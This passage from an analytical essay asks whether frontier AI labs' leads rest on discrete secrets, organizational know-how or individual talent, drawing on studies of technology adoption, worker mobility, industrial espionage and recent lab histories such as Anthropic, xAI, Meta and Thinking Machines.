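A firm can also receive a better technique for free and still not use it. For *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) invented a cutting tool for soccer-ball makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. It fits more pentagons onto each sheet of artificial leather and lowers total costs by about 1%, in an industry with average profit margins of 8%. The cutting pattern is close to a discrete secret, since it would fit on one page and using it requires few other changes. The researchers gave the tool to 35 firms in May 2012 and expected them to adopt it quickly. After 15 months, only five had used it to make more than 1,000 balls.

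The cutters were the main obstacle. More than 90% of the firms pay them by the piece, and the new tool slows them down, at least while they learn to use it. Cutters would lose pay while the owner got the savings, so some misled their employers about how well the tool worked.

In a second experiment, the researchers offered one cutter and one printer in each of a random group of firms a bonus of about a month's pay if they could show the owner that they had mastered the tool. Of the 13 firms in that group that had not yet adopted it, five did so within six months, while none of the 13 comparison firms did. The two bonuses came to $270 and the tool would save the median firm about $413 a month, so an owner who paid them could have recovered the money in three weeks. The samples are small, but they show that having a secret and getting an organization to use it can be separate problems.

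Frontier labs pay many of their researchers partly in shares, which gives those researchers more reason to want a good method to succeed. But a research team whose method would lose out to one copied from a rival lab has much the same reason as the cutters to report that the copied method doesn't work.

### A Toyota factory with General Motors workers

General Motors (GM) closed its car plant in Fremont, California, in 1982. The plant was among GM's least productive, and often at least a fifth of its workers were absent. Production resumed there in 1984 under New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a joint venture in which Toyota ran the factory and GM sold its main products. Most of NUMMI's workers came from the old plant. *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) puts their share at 85%, while *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper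 and Henderson, 2014) reports 99% for assembly workers when production began.

By 1986 NUMMI was almost as productive as the factory in Takaoka, Japan, that Toyota had modeled it on. The table shows hours of labor per car. The adjusted figures allow for differences in the size of the car, its options, the welding and workers' breaks.

| Plant | Unadjusted hours | Adjusted hours |
|---|---|---|
| GM Fremont, 1978 | 43.1 | 29.1 |
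| NUMMI, 1986 | 20.8 | 19.6 |
| Toyota Takaoka | 18.0 | 18.0 |

The adjustments reduce the improvement from about half to a third. Toyota's cars were also easy to build in ways that the adjustments may not capture. But most of the workforce was the same and the gap with Japan nearly disappeared, which is hard to explain without the change in management.

At the old plant, 82 industrial engineers defined how people worked. NUMMI had none, and its teams set their own standards, down to individual movements, and were expected to keep improving them. Absenteeism fell to about 3%. Fear of unemployment may have helped, since 40% of the displaced workers still had no job at the end of 1983. But NUMMI still ranked among the world's most productive plants seven years after it opened, so that fear is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The head of the union's bargaining committee told Adler that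 workers would have gone back to their old ways if the old managers had returned.

GM entered the NUMMI joint venture to learn Toyota's methods. Between 1980 and 1985 it also spent more than $45 billion on acquisitions and automation, more than Toyota and Honda were then worth together. Yet Helper and Henderson find that GM took more than two decades to imitate Toyota's practices consistently. Its managers at first denied that Toyota was more productive, then attributed its advantage to tools and inventory systems. Helper and Henderson repeat a story in which a GM vice president ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make another plant look the same. The manager knew at once that a photograph could not capture motivation or good relations with the union.

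Even after GM understood Toyota better, its own history made Toyota's practices hard to adopt. One NUMMI worker recalled that in the old days people avoided showing a neighbor how to do their job, in case management gave both jobs to one of them. Workers with that experience had good reason to doubt a promise that their suggestions would not lead to job losses.

*Learning through alliances* (Inkpen, 2005) is more favorable to GM, and counts knowledge from NUMMI as a key factor in GM's steady improvement in quality and productivity. *Knowledge transfer and international joint ventures* (Inkpen, 2008) concludes that a systematic effort to transfer knowledge can overcome causal ambiguity. The more and less favorable views of GM are compatible, because GM did learn, but too slowly to avoid bankruptcy in 2009.

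In Fremont, Mumbai and postwar Italy, the firms that improved had help from people who already knew the methods. Firms that had to learn by themselves, such as the competitors of the trained Italian firms, improved little or took many years. A frontier lab won't send its managers to train a rival's staff, so a rival that can't hire those managers has to learn by itself, as those competitors did.

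### Trying to build a frontier lab with money

Nobody has run a randomized trial on AI labs, but several rich companies have tried since 2023 to reach the frontier or return to it. The table counts a company as having reached the frontier once one of its models took first place on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. This test is generous because users may prefer a model for its style.

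| Company | Start | Main resources | Time to the frontier | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Founded March 2023 | 100,000-chip cluster, built in about four months in 2024 | 23 months (Grok 3) | Behind the leaders |
| Google | Merged its two AI groups, Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 | Both groups' researchers, its own chips | 16 months (experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro) | One of the three leaders |
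| Microsoft | Formed its consumer AI group in March 2024 | Cloud business, staff from the startup Inflection | Not reached | Relies heavily on other companies' models |
| Amazon | Set up a central AI team in 2023 | Cloud business, its own chips, over $100 billion of capital spending in 2025 | Not reached | Relies heavily on other companies' models |
| Apple | Presented its own models in June 2024 | Large profits, but far less spending on data centers than Google, Microsoft or Amazon | Not reached | Agreed in January 2026 to base its models on Google's |

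xAI is the best evidence that a newcomer can catch up. It started with no chips, code or data of its own, and within two years it had a model that users ranked first. Money wasn't all it had, though. Its founders came from OpenAI, DeepMind and other leading labs, much as Anthropic's had come from OpenAI, so they brought practical experience with them.

Staying at the frontier has been harder. The company is now part of SpaceX and is called SpaceXAI. It still releases models often. Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, was its first model trained with Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools (Moon, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, 2026). Grok 4.6 followed about five weeks later (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026). That same month an investment site published McIntyre's *Musk Loses The AI Race* (2026),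 and in December Pejic wrote in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (2026) that Grok lacks clout in the market. The last two articles are opinion pieces, and a good model can sell badly, but the strongest public models in late 2026 do come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Google reached first place by this measure seven months faster than xAI, but it had invented the transformer and had far more researchers. It was also never far behind, and announced its first Gemini models only eight months after the merger. Putting two rival groups under one management may have helped the recovery, but Google also made AI a much higher priority at the same time, and the effects can't be separated. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thinks Google later fell behind again, perhaps because of internal politics or a lack of focus. Less than four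 months later, Pejic named Google and Anthropic the two likely winners, largely because Google owns its chips, cloud and distribution. Neither writer has a way to measure how well Google's labs are organized.

Microsoft and Amazon are harder to reconcile with the view that money is enough. Pejic writes that in frontier AI "cash often translates linearly to model quality", yet notes that both companies work heavily with other developers' models. The relationship isn't linear even in the regression that Mertens and colleagues fit, where each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to model quality. That doesn't explain why two of the world's richest companies, with enormous data centers, have not built a leading model.

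Microsoft and Amazon may not have tried as hard. Siegler reports that both chief executives have said they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier, and that both companies are large investors in OpenAI and Anthropic. Until October 2025, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI also barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) on its own. But Siegler notes that it is easy for companies behind the frontier to dismiss its importance, and that both companies still have teams that seem to be working toward it. Amazon says it still wants a frontier model, although Siegler links to a report that it is phasing out most of its own Nova models.

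Total spending is also a poor measure of what a company puts into its own models. Much of Amazon's capital spending pays for computers it rents to customers, including Anthropic. If Amazon gave its own researchers only a small share, its weak results would be evidence about compute and strategy, but little evidence about know-how. Public accounts don't show that share. Equal spending on AI has not produced equal models, but nobody knows whether equal spending on training and experiments would have.

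The evidence from factories and labs rules out the strong form of the third premise, that rivals can't reproduce a leader's practices at all. Toyota's methods worked in Fremont, and xAI reached the frontier in two years. The evidence is consistent with a weaker form, that practices transfer quickly only when experienced people bring them and the organization has a strong reason to change. NUMMI and xAI also had the advantage of a fresh start, while GM's other plants had to change existing habits, and Microsoft, Amazon and Apple built their AI teams inside large established companies. This may partly explain their different results, but Google recovered without a fresh start, and with five AI companies the pattern could easily be chance.

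## What leaves with the people who leave

The newcomers that caught up quickly, including xAI, hired people who had already done the work elsewhere. Any lab can try to hire a rival's staff, and whether the rival's lead survives depends on what those people take with them. A lead could rest on secrets, know-how, or individual talent. Some researchers may be better at choosing experiments or spotting errors, and they would be better at any company. These three explanations predict different results when people move.

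| If a lead rests on | One person moves | A team moves together | The old employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete secrets | One informed person is enough for the rival to catch up | The rival gains little more than one person would bring | Keeps its knowledge but loses its lead |
| Individual talent | The person performs as well as before | Each member performs as well as before | Loses what those people contributed |
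| Organizational capital | The person performs worse, and the rival gains little | The team keeps more of its performance, and the rival gains slowly | Loses little while enough people stay |

Most research on job changes compares talent with organizational capital and contains little about secrets. Stock analysts circulate their forecasts and surgeons publish their techniques, so neither group has many secrets to take to a new employer.

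### Star analysts

In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004), Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 US investment banks from 1988 to 1996. They counted analysts as stars if they appeared in *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual ranking, which is based on scores from money managers. Most analysts who switch banks still live around New York, cover the same industry and serve the same clients, so a change in their performance probably comes from the change of employer.

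In the year after a move, 46% of the analysts did poorly. Performance fell by about 20% on average and was still below its old level five years later. It fell most for analysts who left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one. The drop lasted two years for analysts who moved between banks with similar resources. Analysts who moved up to a big bank often had no drop, though they didn't improve either. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch spent three days trying to get information that an assistant at Merrill would have found in less than an hour.

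*Can They Take It With Them?*, a 2008 paper on star analysts, compares those who changed firms alone with those who brought colleagues. Performance fell especially sharply among those who moved alone, while those who moved with teammates showed no significant decline in the short or long run.

Part of the average drop would have happened anyway, because banks tend to hire analysts after unusually good years, which are partly luck. But this should affect analysts who bring colleagues as much as those who move alone, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. The difference might arise because analysts who can persuade colleagues to follow them are better to begin with. The ranking also rewards accessibility and service, so analysts who move alone may drop partly because they no longer have the old bank's sales force.

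Moving in large numbers didn't guarantee success. When the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equity business took 70 people to County NatWest. Most of the stars left within two years, and County NatWest gave up trying to become a leading bank. Barclays' investment bank hired 40 of Drexel's analysts and salespeople the same year and dropped its plan after losses. Groysberg and colleagues write that none of the institutions that tried this over two decades made much progress.

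Hiring a star can also hurt the people already there. Research on financial analysts by Fabrizio Ferraro and Matteo Prato, described in IESE Insight, found that lower-status colleagues can lose resources to the new star and perform worse. In an AI lab, the most important of those resources would be chips.

### Surgeons at several hospitals

Heart surgeons provide a cleaner comparison because many operate at more than one hospital in the same period, with the same talent and training at each. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, used data on 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals and adjusted patients' death rates for how ill the patients were. A surgeon's patients at a given hospital were less likely to die if the surgeon had recently done more operations there, but operations at other hospitals made no significant difference.

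So part of what surgeons gain from practice seems to be familiarity with one hospital's staff and equipment. Some of the causation may run the other way, since hospitals may send more patients to surgeons whose results there are good. If the effect is real, it suggests that people can regain lost performance fairly quickly, because the surgeons' results depended on recent practice. A researcher who needs three months to learn a new lab's code and colleagues loses much less than the analysts did.

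### Firms that hire from better firms

*Productivity Spillovers across Firms through Worker Mobility* (Stoyanov and Zubanov, 2012) traced job changes between Danish manufacturers from 1995 to 2007. Firms that hired workers from more productive ones became more productive themselves, with gains equivalent to 0.35% a year for an average firm. According to the World Bank's *The impact of hiring workers from more productive firms*, the gains lasted four years on average and were twice as large when the worker came from the same sector. Hiring from less productive firms had no effect.

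The gains didn't appear in the year of hiring. That delay hardly matters to a furniture maker, but the top AI labs' leads last only months. If knowledge spread as slowly through an AI lab, part of it would be out of date before it helped.

A gain of 0.35% sounds as if workers carry almost nothing. The model in Stoyanov and Zubanov (2012), in *Productivity Gains from Worker Mobility and their Distribution between Workers and Firms*, shows why this doesn't follow. In slightly simplified form, it is:

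gain in ln TFP = β × η × gap × s

Here β is how strongly output responds to labor, gap is the difference in log productivity between the old and new employers, and s is the newcomers' share of the workforce. η is how much of the old employer's advantage the newcomers carry, from 0 (none) to nearly 1 (almost all). Suppose β is 0.3 and 2% of a firm's staff have just come from firms 1.92 times as productive, which makes the gap 0.65. Even if they carry the whole advantage, the firm gains only 0.3 × 1 × 0.65 × 0.02, or about 0.4%. The paper's estimate for Danish manufacturing as a whole is 0.13% a year, about a tenth of the sector's annual TFP growth. The total gain can therefore be small even if each worker carries much of the old employer's advantage.

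The formula also assumes that the gain grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. That is reasonable for talent and for know-how that people pass on by working with others, but not for secrets. One engineer who knows a better firing schedule can raise the output of a whole brickworks, and a second engineer who knows the same schedule adds no further gain. The Danish results show that something valuable moves with workers, but they can't show how much of it is secret.

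Better-run firms may be more likely to attract staff from good employers, which could explain the productivity gains that follow such hiring. Stoyanov and Zubanov still find gains after controlling for up to five years of earlier productivity and for workers' education, experience and pay. These controls weaken the objection but don't remove it, because a firm can hire well just as it starts to improve for some other reason.

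### Companies that hire AI workers

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, apply a similar method to AI workers, using about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023. They count people as AI workers if their job titles or descriptions contain certain keywords. Of 3,502 public companies, 2,189 had hired such workers, from 15,964 other firms. For each company, they average the share of AI workers at the firms it hired from. A higher average goes with more sales from the same inputs, with a coefficient of about 0.005, so doubling the average goes with about 0.35% more sales.

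Wang and colleagues' main finding is that companies gained when they hired from firms that ran many experiments or had flat hierarchies, and gained little or nothing otherwise. They conclude that such firms produce generalists, who carry more useful knowledge with them. If so, a rival lab would gain more from hiring a researcher who had worked on the whole training process than from hiring a specialist in one part of it.

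The measure of flatness makes this doubtful. It is a firm's number of employees divided by its number of management levels, which can be at most 12. A company with 100,000 employees and 12 levels scores 8,333, while a startup with 600 employees and four levels scores 150. The measure therefore depends mostly on size, and the result may only mean that companies gain by hiring from large firms. When the regression includes both flatness and experimentation, only flatness remains significant. The study also compares companies within an industry instead of tracking each one over time, so much of the pattern could arise because good companies hire from other good companies.

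*Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI* (Baviskar, Wu and colleagues, 2025) finds much larger gains from a much smaller group. The researchers identified about 2,000 of the most cited AI scientists and traced some 22,000 of their former students and postdocs in the United States. Companies that hired them had TFP gains of 8–13%, which grew over time. This favors talent as the explanation, since a few unusually well-trained people seem to make a large difference. But a company that can attract such people is probably investing heavily in other ways, and the data collection was still incomplete. The growth in gains also suggests that companies need time to use what the new staff know.

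Both studies mainly cover companies that use AI, in industries from retail to manufacturing. A retailer has far more to learn from its first machine learning expert than Google has from one more researcher. Evidence of what happens at the frontier can come only from the labs' own history, which includes three useful cases.

| Organization | Who moved | Early resources | First model near the top |
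|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 11 people from OpenAI by June 2021 | $124 million by May 2021, about $700 million by April 2022 | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024, after about 38 months |
| Meta's new lab | More than 50 researchers and engineers from several labs by August 2025 | Company-wide capital spending of about $72 billion in 2025 and up to $145 billion planned for 2026 | Muse Wonder Full, October 2026, after 15 months |
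| Thinking Machines | About 30 people at launch in February 2025, most of them from OpenAI | $2 billion in July 2025 | Not among the strongest public models after 21 months |

### The group that founded Anthropic

OpenAI's *Organizational update* announced in December 2020 that Amodei and "a handful" of colleagues were leaving to start a new project. By the following June, AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counted Amodei, his sister Daniela and at least nine others among those who had left. *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, an online discussion, lists Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Sam McCandlish and Tom Henighan, who had worked on how performance improves with scale. Anthropic (2021) said its team had also worked on learning from human preferences, which later became central to training chatbots.

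The people who left OpenAI moved as a team, and their experience was varied enough that they could reproduce much of its way of working. Within a year, in December 2021, Anthropic published results from a model with 52 billion parameters. It had a version of its chatbot Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back until March 2023. The 38 months in the table, which run until Claude 3 Opus took first place on LMArena, therefore overstate how long the team needed to build a good model. xAI passed the same test in 23 months with far more money.

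OpenAI had already described GPT-3's design, size and training data in a long paper, so secrets can't have been the main thing Anthropic's founders took with them. Their experience seems to have mattered more, such as knowing how large training runs fail and what to do when that happens. The cost of entry was also low. Outside estimates put GPT-3's final training run at under $5 million, so the first $124 million Anthropic raised would have paid for about 25 such runs.

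If OpenAI's lead had rested on the talent of the people who left, the company should have lost ground. Instead it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, some 20 months after they left, and GPT-4 led the field for a year. OpenAI has survived other losses too. *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*, a post from August 2024, notes that only three of OpenAI's eleven founders were still there. This fits the organizational capital model, which predicts that a firm can keep its lead if enough people stay. But OpenAI also had Microsoft's money for chips and could hire almost anyone it wanted, so it may have replaced the talent it lost.

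### Meta's hiring campaign

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, which fell short of its rivals. In June the company agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new lab called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta reportedly offered leading researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million (cited in Wang et al.). By August it had hired more than 50 researchers and engineers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, according to press accounts. Three researchers in Zurich who had moved together from DeepMind to OpenAI in late 2024 moved together again, to Meta, about half a year later.

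The research on analysts suggests that such a campaign would go poorly. Most of the hires moved from stronger labs to a weaker one, and few had worked together before. Their pay was enormous, and their new colleagues were resentful. At least two returned to OpenAI within weeks. In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division.

The lab did better than that forecast predicted. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented the lab's first model in April 2026, nine months after the lab opened. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presented two stronger models in October. Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026) reports that the better one scored 56 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. That put it behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 53. However, GPT-6 Astra held the record on Epoch AI's index at the time, so Meta's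 exact position depends on the index used. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November.

Meta has also done well with small models. According to Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), Muse Ember matches the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task. These costs depend on each company's prices, so they are weak evidence that Meta's training is more efficient.

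Meta already had plenty of compute before the hiring campaign, so compute alone doesn't explain the recovery well. Behemoth, the largest version of Llama 4, used 288 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens. The formula C = 6 × N × D puts its training compute at about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, more than three-quarters of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Meta announced Behemoth but didn't release it. Meta lacked something other than a large training run, and the people it hired may have supplied it.

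But Meta made other large changes in the same months. 卜's *SemiAnalysis：Meta AI有望半年内超越谷歌，与OpenAI、Anthropic形成三足鼎立* summarizes a July 2026 analysis by SemiAnalysis, the research firm that had published Sernau's memo about moats. SemiAnalysis reported that Meta had moved 3,000 engineers to building exercises for reinforcement learning and planned to install 7 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026. It expected Meta to have more compute than OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of the year and to pass Google within six months. Because Meta's staff and budget changed together, nobody can say how much each contributed to its results.

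If Meta had lacked only secrets, it should have caught up as soon as it could finish a new training run, because by August 2025 it employed people from every leading lab. Fifteen months is slow by that standard, but the delay isn't strong evidence against the secrets account, since Meta also had to build data and software before that run. On the organizational account, Meta was surprisingly fast, because it assembled a competitive organization from strangers in little more than a year. Know-how that rivals can rebuild that quickly still protects a lead of a few months, but not one of several years.

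### Thinking Machines

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines in February 2025. Her co-founders included John Schulman and Barret Zoph, who had both led post-training at OpenAI. The company therefore had people who knew how OpenAI's recent models were made. Schulman had also seen Anthropic's methods, having left OpenAI to work there six months earlier. If one informed person could bring a lab's lead to a new company, Thinking Machines should have been a serious competitor almost from the start.

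Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in its first six months, nearly three times what Anthropic had raised by the spring of 2022. But the cost of competing had risen much faster. Anthropic's first round could pay for many training runs the size of GPT-3's, whereas $2 billion was less than 3% of Meta's capital spending in 2025. In March 2026 Thinking Machines agreed with Nvidia on at least a gigawatt of new chips, to be installed starting in 2027. Until then it could not have tested whether its staff's knowledge was enough to reach the frontier.

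It also may not have been trying to build a leading model as quickly as possible. Its first product, Tinker, came out in October 2025 and lets customers tune open-weight models made by other developers. A company selling such tools can be well organized without having a leading model of its own.

Then Thinking Machines' founders began to leave. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Three of the six founders had gone within a year. OpenAI had kept its lead through comparable losses, but it had years of shared practice and hundreds of people who could teach newcomers. Thinking Machines had had about 11 months to build either. A young lab's know-how is still mostly in the heads of a few people, who are close to the key talent that Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou describe, people who leave when someone offers more. Zoph and Metz were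 going back to colleagues and systems they knew, and people who change labs should lose least in that case.

### Who moves, and where the chips are

Researchers who change labs aren't a random sample. Meta made its largest offers to people with famous results, some of whom had been lucky in their projects or colleagues, and it hired only those who accepted. People who leave for a startup may be more confident than those who stay, or less happy with their lab's direction. A lab that has already begun to decline also loses more people, which makes departures look more harmful than they are.

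High pay doesn't establish how much people take with them. In the Danish data, workers who brought knowledge from better firms got only 5% of the resulting gain, while their new employers kept 80% and other workers got the rest. Offers of hundreds of millions of dollars suggest that AI researchers keep a much larger share, and that the labs bidding for them think their performance will carry over. But 85% of the people Groysberg and colleagues interviewed on Wall Street wrongly thought an analyst's performance didn't depend on the employer.

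The effect of compute is even harder to separate from the effect of staff. Researchers want to work where they can run large experiments, and investors give money for chips to companies with well-known researchers. Labs therefore tend to gain or lose both together, and three cases are far too few to estimate the two effects separately. A clean test would move a whole lab's staff to another employer and leave the chips unchanged. That nearly happened in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's compute. The board reinstated Altman within days, and the employees stayed.

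## What rivals learn from products, papers and theft

A rival can learn from a leader without hiring anyone, by buying its product, reading its papers, training on its model's outputs or stealing its files. If these methods are enough for the rival to catch up, the lead rested on information, as the secrets account holds.

The case that secrets explain AI labs' leads is stronger than the evidence from car plants and weaving mills suggests. Every leading lab employs people who can manage a large training run, and staff who change employers spread that skill further. Because all the competitors have it, it can't explain why one of them is ahead this month, but something that one lab knows and the others haven't yet learned can. Some of the field's largest gains, such as the transformer, can be described in a research paper, and leads last only months, about as long as it takes for news to get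 out and for a rival to finish a training run. On this view, a lab needs know-how to reach the frontier, and secrets determine how the labs there rank.

Amodei's claim that some secrets worth $100 million are a few lines of code supports this view. He told CFR he was sure people were trying to steal them, and said they might be succeeding. The $100 million figure is plausible, since that is what a few lines would be worth if they saved a tenth of a $1 billion training run. But a rival without those lines needs only 1.11 times as much compute, which puts it less than a month behind when methods improve fourfold a year. At that rate, an eight-month lead in methods would require about nine such secrets.

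### How quickly industrial knowledge gets out

Economists have measured leaks in other industries. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Edwin Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Rivals would therefore usually hear about a three-year project before the firm had finished it.

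Using the information takes longer. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a 1981 study he wrote with Schwartz and Wagner on the cost and time of legally copying 48 new chemicals, drugs, electronic goods and machines. The costs included all stages from applied research to building a plant and starting sales. On average, an imitator spent 65% as much as the innovator and took 70% as long. Nobody had yet copied 14 of the products, so the figures for those 14 are the innovators' own estimates.

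An innovator can keep a long lead even if a rival quickly learns how its product works. Suppose a product took five years and $100 million to develop, and a rival learns how it works a year after launch. At the average ratios, the rival spends $65 million and releases its copy four and a half years after the original.

The cost of copying also varied widely around the averages. For about half the products, it was either below 40% of the original cost or above 90%. For about one in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing. Mansfield attributes many of these cases to know-how that the innovator had built up through long experience with related products, which wasn't in the patents and which rivals couldn't easily get. So the secrets account fits some products in the sample and the know-how account fits others, though the secrets account apparently fits more.

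Patents gave limited protection. They raised the cost of copying the patented products by a median of 11%, and 60% of the successful patented products had an imitator within four years. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying quicker and cheaper, because the firm would have had to publish what it was keeping secret.

### Why leaks don't close productivity gaps

Rivals learn a lot within a year, yet some factories remain nearly twice as productive as others. These findings are compatible because Mansfield measured when a rival could sell a similar product, not how much labor, fuel and equipment the rival needed to make it.

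Firms are also slow to adopt production techniques that everyone knows about. Mansfield studied a sample of important new techniques in coal mining, steel, railroads and brewing, and found that it generally took more than ten years after the first commercial use for all the major American firms to start using them. The sample included the continuous mining machine, which was not a secret. Some of the delay was probably sensible, since the firms that expected the highest returns tended to adopt first and others may have been waiting for old equipment to wear out.

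Ideas also appear to spread more slowly in citation data than in Mansfield's survey. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* puts the typical lag between firms at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A citation appears only after someone has used an idea and published the result, so rivals could still have heard of the ideas within a year.

The difference between copying a product and making it efficiently matters less in AI than in manufacturing. A brickworks has to make every brick, but a lab can train a model once and then copy the file at almost no cost. An inefficient follower spends more on each training run and, if its model is inefficient too, more on running it, but with enough money it can still match the leader's product.

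### East Germany's industrial spies

The most thorough study of how theft affects productivity is *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), which examines spying by the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. It estimates that without the Stasi's industrial espionage, the ratio of East German to West German TFP would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. A working paper of the same name (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) describes the data and method at length and gives somewhat different estimates.

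The data come from an electronic catalogue that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. It lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that 2,968 informants delivered between 1968 and 1989. The best source, codenamed Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and delivered 5,344 items, while the median informant delivered four. Stasi evaluators had tagged each item with keywords, which Glitz and Meyersson used to match items to 16 industries. About 100,000 items were matched to computers and electronics, by far the most of any industry.

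The researchers then calculated TFP for each industry in both countries and tested whether the gap narrowed after a large delivery of secrets. In simplified form, their regression is:

change in ln(West TFP / East TFP) = −0.049 × (items / output) + patents + initial gap + industry + period + remainder

The left side of the equation covers three years. The items are those received in the previous three years, per million euros of the industry's output, and the patent term is a proxy for each country's own research. An industry that received 1.4 more items per million euros (one standard deviation) closed its gap by about 0.07, or 7%. ITIF (2022), a technology policy think tank, reports a similar figure of 7.3 percentage points from the published version.

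The Stasi may have sent spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only variation from informants already active in 1970, whom the Stasi could not easily move to another industry. The estimated effect grew to −0.066, and to −0.121 when they used the drop in information after productive informants stopped reporting. As a placebo test, they compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries that never saw the stolen material, and found no clear effect. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because there are only 16 industries, but the evidence that theft raised productivity is good.

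A few items seem to have produced most of the gain. From 1980 the Stasi graded much of what it received, and it gave the top grade, "very valuable", to only 2.8% of the graded items. In the working paper, the estimated effect of a top-graded item is more than 70 times that of an average one, which fits the idea that a small number of discrete secrets mattered and most of the rest didn't. But the estimate for the top grade may be partly luck, because items with the second-best grade had no clear effect, while items with low grades seemed to help.

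Stolen information also helped most where East Germany was already close to the West. The effect was about 12 times as large in the quarter of cases with the smallest initial gap as in the quarter with the largest, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. East German engineers presumably had to understand the technology already to use a stolen document. Frontier labs are close to one another, so this evidence suggests they would gain more from theft than rivals further behind.

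Even so, West German industry was 2.89 times as productive as East German industry in 1989, according to the working paper, so the East had reached about 35% of the Western level. If we apply the published estimate to that figure, the East would have reached 30% without the spying. Two decades of unusually successful espionage therefore closed about five points of a 70-point gap. In electronics, where the Stasi concentrated its effort, the West's productivity advantage grew from a factor of 4.8 in 1972 to 5.2 in 1989. Without espionage it would have reached an estimated 6.6.

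Central planning and a trade embargo that kept out Western equipment could each have held East Germany back even if its engineers had known everything, so the remaining gap should not all be credited to Western know-how. Delays in getting stolen material were also part of the problem. In November 1986 the head of the optics and electronics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip, and the Stasi partly filled the order between May and September 1988. At Amodei's rate of progress, an AI lab whose stolen methods were 18 months old would need eight times as much compute to match a rival with current methods.

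Theft may also have weakened East Germany's ability to invent. In the working paper's estimates, industries that received more secrets later applied for fewer patents, roughly one fewer for every nine stolen items. Even so, the researchers value the espionage's benefits at about 7.3 billion Deutsche Mark in 1988, hundreds of times the operating budget that the service's last head reported. A rival lab, or a state acting for one, has a strong reason to steal even if theft won't make it the leader.

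### Proof, method and skill

A rival can obtain three things from a leader: proof that something is possible, the method for doing it, and the skill to carry it out. The East German spies mostly supplied methods. In AI, each channel supplies a different mixture of the three. The table gives a rough judgment of what a competent rival gets from five channels.

| What the rival has | Proof | Method | Skill |
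|---|---|---|---|
| Access to OpenAI's o1 | Yes | Hints | No |
| DeepSeek's paper on R1 | Yes | Most of it | No |
| The full release of Ai2's Olmo 3 | Yes | All of it | Needs less of it |
| A stolen training codebase | Yes | Most of it | Only what the code automates |
| Another model's outputs | Yes | Very little | No, but copies some of the results |

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. It explained the approach only in outline, saying that it had used reinforcement learning and that the model did better with more time to think. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, a little over four months later, in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

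Just knowing that something can be done can be valuable, because it helps a lab decide where to put its people and chips. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first one did. It also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing the program within seven months of its release, although little about it was public.

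Still, the four months between o1 and R1 don't show that anyone could have made R1 that quickly. DeepSeek had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1, in February 2024, seven months before the preview of o1. It already had much of the skill and part of the method, so the proof helped it more than it would have helped a newcomer. Amodei told CFR that Anthropic had also made innovations of this kind after OpenAI's. The speed of these labs is good evidence that a secret can't hold back a skilled rival for long, but we can't infer much from it about unskilled rivals.

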